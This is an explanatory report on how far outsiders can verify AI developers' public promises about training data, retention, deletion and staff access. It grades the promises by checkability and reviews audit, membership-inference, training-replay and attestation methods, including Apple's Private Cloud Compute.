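# AI developers' commitments: which can be verified from outside and which rest on trust

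## What developers promise and what it takes to check a promise

An AI developer's commitment is a public or contractual promise about what the company does or will do. For example, a developer may promise not to train its models on a customer's documents, or to let an outside auditor examine its safeguards. Customers, regulators and rival companies rely on these promises, although most of the conduct involved takes place inside private offices and data centres. How much they can check varies between promises, and often between parts of the same promise.

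The one that business customers tend to meet first is "we do not train on your data". In OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* it appears as a default that covers both what customers send and what the models return. OpenAI has applied the same rule since 1 March 2023 to data that arrives through its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model, unless the customer opts in. Several further promises come with it. Together they make up a set of component claims, meaning factual statements that can each be true or false on their own:

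- OpenAI encrypts data on its way to and from the customer, using version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. An engineer at the customer's end can confirm this in minutes.
- It encrypts stored data too. No customer can look at the disks.
- It has completed a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm's examination of a service company's controls. As OpenAI describes it, the audit concerned controls for security and confidentiality; the description does not mention training data.
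- It keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, with exceptions that include legal duties. Only OpenAI's own systems show whether the logs then disappear.
- It removes data within 30 days after an enterprise customer deletes it, although the deletion tool that OpenAI provides does not reach the logs it keeps for audit and security.
- It does not use the data to train or improve its models. Evidence for this would have to take in every training run the company carries out.

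A customer who hears only the headline may mistake it for a claim that OpenAI keeps nothing, which is false under the default settings. Because the promise applies only "by default", a colleague who opts in on the organisation's behalf ends it without OpenAI breaking it.

### Six families of commitment

The first broad set of promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The White House (2023) presented these as steps to take while it worked on regulation. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies joined on 12 September. The list then included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir. Developers have since made many other commitments, which fall into six groups.

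- Data use. In August 2026 OpenAI announced zero data retention for its most advanced models, an arrangement under which it does not store what eligible API customers send, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*. By October OpenAI and Anthropic were competing over such terms, while companies increasingly wanted guaranteed control of their data, as Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported.
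- Weight security. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run the model. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, companies limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it.
- Deployment restrictions, which set who may use a model and for what. The 2023 signatories agreed to publish each major model's domains of appropriate and inappropriate use.
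- Adherence to a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. In January 2026 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed that auditors measure companies against their own stated safety and security policies.
- Outside scrutiny. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let US officials evaluate models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In September six developers signed an accord with the Trump administration whose four layers of oversight, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* sets out, include an independent external auditor.
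- Pace of training. Several developers had called for slower frontier development before they signed the September accord, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei loudest among them, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted on 30 September 2026. The accord's four layers contain no limit on pace, so promises of this kind come from the companies one by one.

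### Five questions to put to a claim

The idea of judging developers by statements that outsiders can test goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments. In 2026 a group again led by Miles Brundage developed one of that paper's mechanisms, the third-party audit, into a detailed scheme for frontier developers. Chip makers have also begun to build AI processors with the security features that the 2020 paper found only on general-purpose hardware.

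Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already split a large safety claim into subclaims and ask what evidence supports each. A verifier (whoever checks a promise) can split an AI developer's promise into component claims in the same way. Five questions help the verifier sort these claims.

A promise can be checked only if it is precise enough to be false. One of the 2020 paper's examples of claims a developer might make, "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", is precise enough that people could agree on whether it had been broken. They would have to argue at length before agreeing on whether a developer had broken a promise to act in line with society's interests, if they could agree at all. The same goes for much of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others accepted in Britain. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety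 pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December 2026 that they commit the signatories to a "human-centred approach". One commitment in the 2023 text combines precise and vague terms. Outsiders could test whether access is limited to staff whose jobs require it, but it is much harder to test whether an environment is "appropriately secure". Tim Fist, commenting for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, warned that in security especially there is a wide gap between doing something on paper and doing it well enough to matter. Secrecy can also make a promise hard to check. Forlini (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its voluntary framework for vetting models before release. Only the participating companies would therefore know what following it means.

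Whether a promise can be checked also depends on who holds the evidence. Both ends of an encrypted connection can see how it was set up. With a training log, the developer holds the record, and the cloud company that rents out the machines may hold part of it.

A developer that holds the evidence may be able to fake it or, more easily, to select it. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2026 that developers who allow an outside assessment can still shape its timing, scope and publication, and that readers of public results cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld the bad ones. Selection can also take a subtler form. Harack (2026) pointed out in *AI Verification* that a developer who knows the exact tests in advance can prepare a system that passes them and still defeats their purpose.

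It is harder to verify that a company has not done something than that it has. One record can establish that a company ran a safety test, but records can establish that it never ran an undeclared training job only if the verifier knows they are complete. Brundage and colleagues suggested a partial solution in 2020, which is to check computing power. If an auditor finds that a company had more of it than its declared projects used, the auditor has a reason to ask about the rest.

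Last, a finding may not stay true. Developers constantly change models, surrounding software and settings, and an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, according to the 2026 auditing paper. Some promises also have an end point. The 2023 signatories said only that they intended their commitments to last until regulation covered much the same ground.

### The four grades

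The answers place each component claim in one of four grades.

1. Publicly checkable: anyone can test the claim without the developer's help. Encryption on the customer's own connection belongs here.
2. Checkable with access: an outsider can test the claim if the developer or the law grants access to non-public systems or records. The deletion of logs after 30 days is an example, since an auditor with access to the storage systems could look for old ones.
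3. Exposed only by chance: no routine check exists, but a leak, incident, lawsuit or whistleblower may reveal a breach. A claim that managers never press staff to cut a safety test short would fall in this grade.
4. Trust-dependent: no available evidence would let an outsider tell a kept promise from a broken one at the time it matters. Claims too vague to be false end up here. So do many statements about what a company would do in a situation that has not yet arisen.

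A claim's grade depends mostly on who holds the evidence, and the other questions mostly lower it. A log that the developer could rewrite unnoticed is weak support for grade 2, even if the developer shares it freely. A claim that something does not exist or did not happen gets a lower grade when nobody can establish that the records are complete. Grade 2 means that an auditor could test the claim if given access. A claim can have this grade even if nobody has that access, and it remains unchecked until an auditor tests it.

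Each component claim gets its own grade, so one commitment can include claims in all four grades. Each grade also applies as of a date, since a claim in grade 3 in December 2026 may move to grade 2 once a method now in development works outside the laboratory.

### Where evidence comes from, and what each source leaves to trust

Outside testing needs the least cooperation from the developer. A researcher sends questions to a model and studies the answers, and most third-party assessment of AI still relies on public information and publicly available products. Harack describes the usual arrangement as "black box" access, because the training data, algorithms and weights stay hidden. The tester has to trust that the developer serves testers the same system as everyone else, but a provider could, for example, save money by running a weaker model than the one it advertises. Testing is also much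 better at finding a behaviour than at ruling one out.

A cryptographic hash commitment lets a developer prove later that a document has not changed, without revealing it now. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, the smallest change gives an unrelated one, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. To commit to a document *m*, the developer publishes *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function and *r* is a long random number that prevents others from guessing *m* and checking the guess against *c*. Later the developer gives *m* and *r* to a verifier, who recomputes the string and compares it with *c*. A match shows that the document has not changed since *c* was published. It does not show that the document was true or complete, because a developer can also commit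 to a doctored list of training data. The verifier must therefore trust whatever produced the file. Harack describes a design that reduces this need for trust, in which the hardware that runs the computation generates the commitments and a secure data centre overseen by both sides later checks the original data against them.

Remote attestation lets a distant party check which software a chip is running. The chip computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it with a secret key it holds. The distant party verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of a program whose code outsiders have read. Manufacturers often combine this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner. In one early experiment that the 2020 paper cites, training a small image-recognition model inside such an environment increased the time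 per pass through the data from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes and lowered the model's final accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips now support the technique, under the name confidential computing.

Anyone who relies on an attestation still has to trust the chip maker, the secrecy of the keys and the people who read the code. Researchers have broken the underlying assumptions in some cases. Harack thinks current versions are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. An attestation also covers only one machine, so it gives no information about copies of the data on other machines.

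In an audit, an outsider uses material the public cannot see to check an organisation's conduct against a claim or a standard. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues want that material to include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The public has to trust the auditor's skill and independence, which is a problem when the audited company pays for the audit. The researchers recommend disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to fund audits. The auditor also has to rely on the company's honesty to some degree. Of the four assurance levels the researchers propose, only the highest would rule out material deception, and nobody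 can yet carry out an audit at that level.

Inspection means going to look, as arms inspectors do. It suits hardware best, because chips are physical objects that people can count and track, and each can perform only a limited number of operations per second. Code and weights are harder to track because they can be copied so easily. An inspector could compare the computing capacity in a building with the work the developer has declared, but the verifier must still trust that the inspectors saw every building. Human inspectors also remember what they see, which worries the host. Harack argues that code can do part of the inspection instead, since both parties can read every byte of it and write it to retain only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this by inspecting code together and then running it on private data.

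Whistleblowers can reveal what no instrument records, such as who knew of a problem and who overruled them. For this to work, Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020, employees need to know what their company is doing beyond their own work and need a safe way to speak. Leaked documents can provide similar evidence. In September 2026 the New York Times used internal emails to report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public must trust the whistleblower's honesty and understanding of events, or the journalist's choice of documents. A lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because employees may be afraid to speak.

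Litigation can make documents public and require people to testify under oath. According to Duball, a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach was under way in a San Francisco court by the end of September. But courts act after the harm, and only when someone has grounds to sue. A settlement can end a case before the evidence becomes public. Outsiders rely on the parties to hand over complete records and on the judge to notice when they do not.

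### Checking a promise, enforcing it and judging it

Verification can show that a developer broke a promise, but penalising the developer requires enforcement. President Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding", for example, and the administration announced no means of enforcing it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. If a company announces no auditor by then, outsiders will have good reason to think it missed the date, but they will have no remedy. Arms control has long had a similar limit. A treaty's inspection regime lets states see who is complying, but they must decide for themselves whether to respond to a violation with sanctions, a weapons programme of their own, or something else. Even a claim that someone has shown to be false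 may go uncorrected when the people it harms have little power, as the 2020 paper says of its own proposals.

Verifying that a developer kept a promise doesn't show that the promise was a good one. Narrow properties are easier to verify than the general ones that people care about most, so a developer can build an excellent record by promising small things. A precise, checkable promise can also have drawbacks even when it is kept. Zero data retention protects a hospital's records, but it also removes logs that a developer would otherwise use to catch misuse. OpenAI announced its version together with a mechanism meant to detect patterns of misuse without exposing what customers wrote, which adds another claim to check.

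## The promise not to train on customer data

OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers that they will not train on their data, will keep it for a limited time, will let few employees read it, and will delete it on request. Each promise has exceptions, and both companies changed some of their terms in 2025 and 2026. A verifier has to start with the exceptions, because what looks like a breach may be something the customer agreed to.

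### No training, unless someone opts in

Clause 4.2 of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, in a copy from June 2025, lets OpenAI use customer content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to develop or improve its services unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* has a narrower restriction: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services". If a developer's staff read customers' prompts to learn which tasks the model fails at, and then wrote their own exercises for those tasks, OpenAI's clause would seem to forbid it. Under Anthropic's, a lawyer could argue that nobody trained a model on the customer's content, although a separate confidentiality clause may close the gap, because it lets Anthropic use the content only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties under the contract.

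Customers can also permit training on their data. OpenAI counts feedback in the Playground, its test page for developers, as opting in. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that switches on "Development Partner Mode" allows Anthropic to train on whatever the customer submits. Fine-tuning, in which a customer pays to have a model trained further on its own examples, does not break the promise as long as the resulting model serves only that customer.

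For consumers, by contrast, OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and an opt-out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate control for training on full coding environments, and changing the ChatGPT setting does not change it.

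Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user opted in until 2025, when it made training the default unless the user opts out. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in online terms. Anthropic also extended data retention from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. Users can change the setting later, but according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, this does not affect training runs already in progress or models already trained. An employee who pastes a company document into a personal account therefore loses most of the protection in the employer's contract.

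Anthropic may also amend its business terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. Content sent before an amendment is still covered by the older promise, so an auditor would have to know when each document arrived.

### How long the data stays

Anthropic normally deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, and OpenAI applies the same limit to its abuse-monitoring logs. How long OpenAI keeps data depends on the endpoint, the part of the API a customer's software calls. It keeps uploaded files and stored conversations until the customer deletes them. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention for the endpoints that store these, so a customer who has it enabled may still be leaving data there.

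OpenAI keeps some data even from endpoints eligible for zero retention. It retains images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them. To save computing, it may also leave the model's encrypted intermediate calculations from a prompt on the machine for up to 24 hours. It reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. Under one form of withdrawal, called Safety Retention, OpenAI staff may read what its classifiers flag.

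Anthropic changed its retention promise more sharply. On 9 June 2026 it began requiring 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including from customers who had zero-retention agreements. Under its service terms, the rule "supersedes any modified retention commitments". Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* attributes the rule to attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Customers who objected could stay on older models.

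OpenAI used the difference as a selling point. On 19 August, it said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its new misuse monitoring would make such retention unnecessary, and Axios compared the two policies in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and offered some customers zero retention on Fable until the safeguards were ready. A 24 November copy of Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the offer to Fable 5.2 but lets Anthropic modify or withdraw it.

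None of this required Anthropic to break its contracts, but "we keep nothing" was true only for some customers, on some models, between certain dates. Anyone can check what the published terms were on a given day, because archives keep the old versions. But zero retention usually depends on a private agreement, which those archives don't contain.

### Who can read it

By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations from the company's most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic logs each occasion. Some API customers can see part of this record through the service described in Anthropic's *Access Transparency*. For each view by a staff member, they receive an entry within two business days that gives the department and the reason but not the person's name. The service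 does not cover consumer plans, Claude for Enterprise seats or models hosted by Amazon and Google.

Anthropic also adds each entry to a signed log that can only grow, a feature still in beta. A customer can save the state of the log today and check next month that the new log contains the old one unchanged, so Anthropic could not quietly remove an entry. But the entries come from Anthropic's own internal tools, so an engineer who reached the storage by another route would leave no entry. Anthropic tells customers that an empty feed means no human there has viewed their content, which follows only if every route to the content records its use.

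OpenAI's promise goes further for customers with zero retention, whose content its staff are not supposed to be able to review. Its new monitoring system is meant to give OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Customers have to trust OpenAI on this unless they can check what software it is running, which remote attestation may eventually allow.

### Deletion, and the order to stop deleting

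Anthropic promises business customers to destroy their content promptly when they ask, except for copies required by law or held in automated backups. OpenAI promises to return or delete personal data when a contract ends, on the customer's instruction. It tells consumers in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* that it will erase a chat within 30 days after they delete it, unless it must keep the chat for legal or security reasons or has already removed the link to the user's account. OpenAI also keeps a record of each erasure request to verify its own compliance, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). An auditor could pick requests at random from those records and check whether any of the data remains.

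The legal exception proved important in a lawsuit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. OpenAI confirmed in June that it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, VentureBeat reported. Many users were angry, and one post asking whether "deleted" chats were being saved for a judge drew more than a million views.

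OpenAI assured customers that the order did not change its training policies. The order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because there were no logs to preserve for them. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside. In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld a separate order in the same litigation requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations.

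OpenAI kept to its terms throughout, because they made an exception for legal obligations. Yet for four months, users who pressed "delete" got the same confirmation as before, and nothing in the product showed that their chats stayed on OpenAI's servers. People learned of it from a court file and the company's own announcement. An auditor who searched for old logs that summer would have found them, but would have needed the court order to tell whether OpenAI had broken its promise. A 30-day limit applies only until someone with authority orders otherwise, and a court can order a company to preserve any data it has.

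Lawsuits like this are less likely to produce evidence about Anthropic's promises to business customers. Its commercial terms send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, and customers waive the right to join a class action. Each side's liability is generally limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

### What SOC 2 and ISO auditors look at

Companies often answer questions about these promises by pointing to certificates. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm judges a company's controls (its rules, procedures and technical restrictions) against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which others to add. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the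 design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, which OpenAI cites, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

Auditors do most of their testing on samples. For example, an auditor might pick some people from a list of former employees and check that their accounts were closed in time. This can give real evidence about staff access. The confidentiality category is also relevant to deletion, because it includes a criterion on disposing of confidential information. Whether a company uses data for its stated purposes falls under the privacy category, which is not one of the two that OpenAI names.

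For ISO/IEC 27001, a certification body checks whether the company has a functioning system for managing information security, within a scope the company defines, and returns each year for a shorter audit. OpenAI also lists ISO/IEC 27018, which covers personal data in public clouds and is closer to the promise not to train on customer data. Under one of its controls, a cloud provider should not process customers' personal data for purposes independent of the customers' instructions, so training on that data without permission would violate the control. The control does not cover source code or business plans that contain no personal data.

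In both kinds of audit, the auditor tests the controls that the company has described and does not routinely search its training sets for customers' documents. If one of those controls is a filter that keeps business accounts' data out of training, the auditor may check that the filter was on. If the company lists no such control, it can pass without the auditor checking whether it trains on customer data, so the certificate alone does not show that the promise was kept. A customer can ask for the full SOC 2 report, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and see whether it lists a control on training data.

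OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since January 2026, allows some customers to request their own audit once a year, at their own expense, to the extent that data protection law requires. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its existing audit reports instead. The addendum defines "Customer Data" as personal data, so the audit right is of little use to a company worried about its source code. The results are OpenAI's confidential information, so a customer that found a problem could not freely warn other customers.

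### Searching the model for a customer's text

A customer who cannot inspect the training data can still test the model using membership inference, an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data.

The test relies on how language models learn. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training texts. The tester calculates the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. The loss is low when those probabilities are high. A low loss alone is weak evidence that the model was trained on the text, since a model can predict a standard rental contract well without having seen that copy. Better methods compare the loss with those of reference models, some trained on the text and some not.

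Researchers often score these methods by AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen outside text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several methods on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. The paper attributes this partly to the large training sets, which a model typically goes through only about once, and partly to how much outside texts overlap with the training texts.

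Hayes and colleagues tested whether the methods had been too weak by training many reference models of up to a billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). No customer could afford to do this for a frontier model. AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and many verdicts on individual texts varied so much with the randomness of training that they amounted to coin flips. The methods work better when a developer fine-tunes on a small set and repeats each text several times. But most commercial APIs do not return the probabilities of a text that the user supplies, so an outsider often cannot compute the loss.

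Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can bound how often such a test wrongly implicates a developer, a problem that better methods would not solve. To know this false positive rate, the tester must know what score the text would get from the same model trained without it. Only the developer could train that model, and doing so would be enormously expensive. Testers therefore use other texts that were supposedly not in the training data, such as articles published after training ended. But newer articles differ in their dates, names and events. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated the supposed training texts from the others in popular test sets without using the model, and did better than the published methods. Those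 methods' good scores may therefore have come from the choice of texts.

A customer can solve this problem with randomness. Suppose it makes up 1,000 random strings in the same format, draws one by lot, and includes it in the documents it sends to the developer. Later the customer has the new model score all 1,000. If the model never trained on the planted string, nothing sets that string apart from the other 999, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, whatever else is in the training data. The customer doesn't need a reference model, because it made the random draw itself and knows the odds exactly. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) used planted strings in *The Secret Sharer* and measured their "exposure", which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible strings minus the base-2 logarithm of the planted string's rank. A string that ranks first among 1,000 has an exposure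 of about 10 bits.

For the result to convince others, the customer should publish a hash commitment to the list and the draw before the model appears. Otherwise, the customer could see which string ranked first and then claim to have drawn it. If 1,000 customers ran the test against an innocent developer, about one would get a false alarm, so a serious accusation should rest on a longer list or on several strings. The customer must also rule out that the developer had permission to train on the string, since a colleague may have opted in or someone may have pasted the document into a personal account.

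Planted strings are much weaker as evidence that a developer kept its promise. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) placed invented sequences in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They could not detect medium-length sequences repeated 100 times. Detection reached an AUC of 0.75 for longer sequences repeated many more times. A developer that removes duplicates and gibberish from its data, as most do for ordinary reasons, would often remove the strings but keep the documents around them. A dishonest developer could also have another model paraphrase the data before training.

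### Replaying the training run

Testers who look only at the finished model have to infer its history. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed instead, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, that the developer document the history in a form that others can check. They called this a proof of training data. It built on an older idea, proof of learning, in which someone shows by similar records that they did the work of training a model. In outline:

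1. The developer commits to the random seed, which fixes the model's starting weights and other random choices. Without this step it could start from weights that already contain hidden training.
2. During training it saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at regular intervals. It publishes hash commitments to these, to the training code, and to the data in the order of use.
3. The verifier picks segments between checkpoints at random, after the commitments are public.
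4. For each segment the developer supplies the starting checkpoint, the code and the data. The verifier repeats the training steps and compares the outcome with the next checkpoint.
5. The verifier searches the committed data for the customer's documents.

If the developer secretly added a document in one segment, the replay of that segment should end at different weights. The verifier can replay a random sample of segments rather than the whole run. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% of segments false and 300 checks, the chance is about 95%. In a run of 10,000 segments, those checks would use about 3% of the original computing.

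Customer data is hard to catch with these checks because there may be so little of it. A customer's 100 million tokens are a hundred-thousandth of a run on 10 trillion tokens. They could all fit in one of the 10,000 segments, and 300 checks would then find the false segment only 3% of the time. Choi and colleagues added a test that can help and needs less computation. Models briefly fit recent training data unusually well, so the verifier can look in a checkpoint for traces of the data that came just before it, without repeating the training.

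Rounding also complicates replay, because graphics chips do not always add numbers in the same order. An honest replay therefore ends close to the recorded checkpoint but does not match it exactly. The verifier must allow some tolerance, and a forger can try to keep a false record within it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the discrepancy in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reproducing training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip for models of 23 million and 117 million parameters.

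*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer can prove mathematically that it trained a model correctly, without showing the verifier any of the data. The verifier can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but the developer needs about 15 minutes per training step to produce it for a model with 10 million parameters. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and take a great many steps to train.

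Replay at frontier scale is still a research plan. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that it requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data, which they consider hard to achieve. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list the detection of data and code designed to fool a partial replay as an open problem. Both papers deal with rival states. A company that promises not to train on invoices may be less determined to defeat verification, but it has the same incentive to keep its training methods from outsiders.

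Even a perfect replay would prove only that a particular set of weights came from a particular set of data, not that the developer trained no other models. Suppose a developer trains model A on its declared data and, on other machines, trains model B on customer documents. It shows the verifier only A's records, and every segment passes. The developer could use B internally or sell it under another name. It could also use B to write practice problems and summaries, and add these to A's declared data. The replay of A would still succeed, and a search of that data for the customers' documents would find nothing, although A had learned from them indirectly.

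Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing as separate tasks. Accounting for a developer's chips could help with the search, but mostly for large runs. Their proposals concern thousands of chips working for months, whereas a few machines can fine-tune an existing model on one customer's files in an afternoon.

### How the claims grade

The promise not to train on customer data contains two claims, one about a particular model and one about all the developer's models. The first belongs in grade 2 because an auditor with access could search a named model's training data today, though the developer could hand over an edited copy. Replay would make the evidence much harder to fake but would not change the grade. The claim that no model learned from the data belongs in grade 3 because no one can establish that the list of training runs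 is complete. A string planted in the data, a whistleblower or a regulator might expose a breach. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Everalbum, a photo app, had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required the company to delete models it had built from users' photos.

Promises about retention and deletion can likewise be only partly verified, because an auditor who finds no old records where they would normally be stored still cannot easily rule out a copy elsewhere. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the broadest claim, that the company "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". The claim about the past is in grade 3, and no evidence available today could settle the one about the future.

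| Claim | Grade in December 2026 | Grade with methods in development |
|---|---|---|
| The published terms forbid training on business data by default | 1 | 1 |
| The training data of a named model does not include the customer's content | 2, on records the developer could edit | 2, with replay to test the records |
| The developer has trained no model on the content | 3 | 2 for large runs if chip accounting works; 3 for small ones |
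| The developer deletes ordinary logs within the stated period | 2 | 2 |
| The developer deletes stored content on request | 2 | 2 |
| No other copy remains | 3 | 3, unless attested software prevents copying |
| Recorded staff views stay in the customer's log unchanged | 2, for enrolled customers | 2 |
| Staff have no unrecorded way to read the content | 3 | 2, if attested hardware keeps the keys from staff |
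| The developer will never train on the content without permission | 4 | 4 |

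## Private cloud services that prove what software they run

Customers usually have to take an AI company's word on whether it kept a copy of their prompts. Apple has tried to do better with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service it launched in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone or a Mac. Apple promises that PCC's servers use a request only to answer it, keep nothing afterwards, and give nobody at Apple a way to read it. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's technical overview, acknowledges that researchers generally cannot verify such promises for a cloud AI service. A new version of the software might log prompts by accident, or an administrator might copy live data while fixing an outage, and no outsider would notice.

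Apple restricts what the software on its servers can do and lets outsiders find out which software the servers run. It can't rely on end-to-end encryption, which keeps the operators of messaging apps from reading messages, because a model has to read a prompt to answer it.

### What happens to one request

Apple publishes the full software image of every production build of Private Cloud Compute as compiled code, along with the source code of some security-critical parts. The builds leave out standard data-centre tools such as general-purpose logging and remote shells, which let administrators type commands on a distant machine. Anyone with a suitable Mac can run a build in a virtual machine, send it test requests and modify it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards of up to $1 million for an attack that runs the attacker's own code on a server with full privileges,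 and up to $250,000 for getting request data out of the protected servers.

Reading a build is only useful if the data centre runs the same one. Apple therefore enters the hashes of each build's code in a transparency log, a public list that can only grow, like Anthropic's log of staff views. Such logs usually rely on a hash tree, in which the operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single root hash remains. Anyone with an old root can check that a later log keeps the old entries unchanged. The proof is short because a tree with a million entries has only about 20 levels. An operator could still try to show one user a different log from everyone else's, so researchers have to compare what they see.

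Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a build to publish the image. During that time, phones may send data to servers whose software no outsider has read. But the logged hash commits Apple to the exact code, so Apple cannot later publish a different version and pass it off as the original.

When a server starts, its hardware runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, protects the key that decrypts requests. The server's attestation links this key to the hashes of the running code.

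The phone then verifies the server's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the machine, and looks for the attested hashes in the public log. Only if both checks succeed does the phone encrypt the request to that server's key and send it. The machines that route the request cannot decrypt it. An engineer who put unlogged software on a server would therefore receive no readable requests, so users don't have to trust that engineer to follow company policy.

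An attacker who had compromised one server might still try to steer a particular person's requests to it. To prevent this, a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request comes from a legitimate device without identifying it. The load balancer proposes a group of servers without knowing who is asking, and the phone encrypts the request only to that group. Suppose an attacker controls 10 of 10,000 servers and each group contains five servers. The attacker could then read about 0.5% of requests. Someone who sent 1,000 requests would have about five read on average, but the attacker could not choose whose requests to read.

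The server deletes each request after answering it. At every restart, the Secure Enclave also replaces the disk's encryption key, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. Trail of Bits, a security firm, points out in its critique *PCC* (2024) that this would not be enough if Apple ever used PCC for training, because the trained weights would retain some of the data. Newer features also complicate the promise to keep nothing. A July 2026 copy of the contents page of Apple's security guide, held by ConductAtlas, lists an agent with "bounded cross-request state". Such an agent has to keep some data between requests, so researchers now need to check when it deletes that data.

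Few users will verify the software themselves. The user study in *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) found that people were more comfortable with more transparent services but had misconceptions about what transparency meant.

### What Google, Meta and the AI developers let outsiders see

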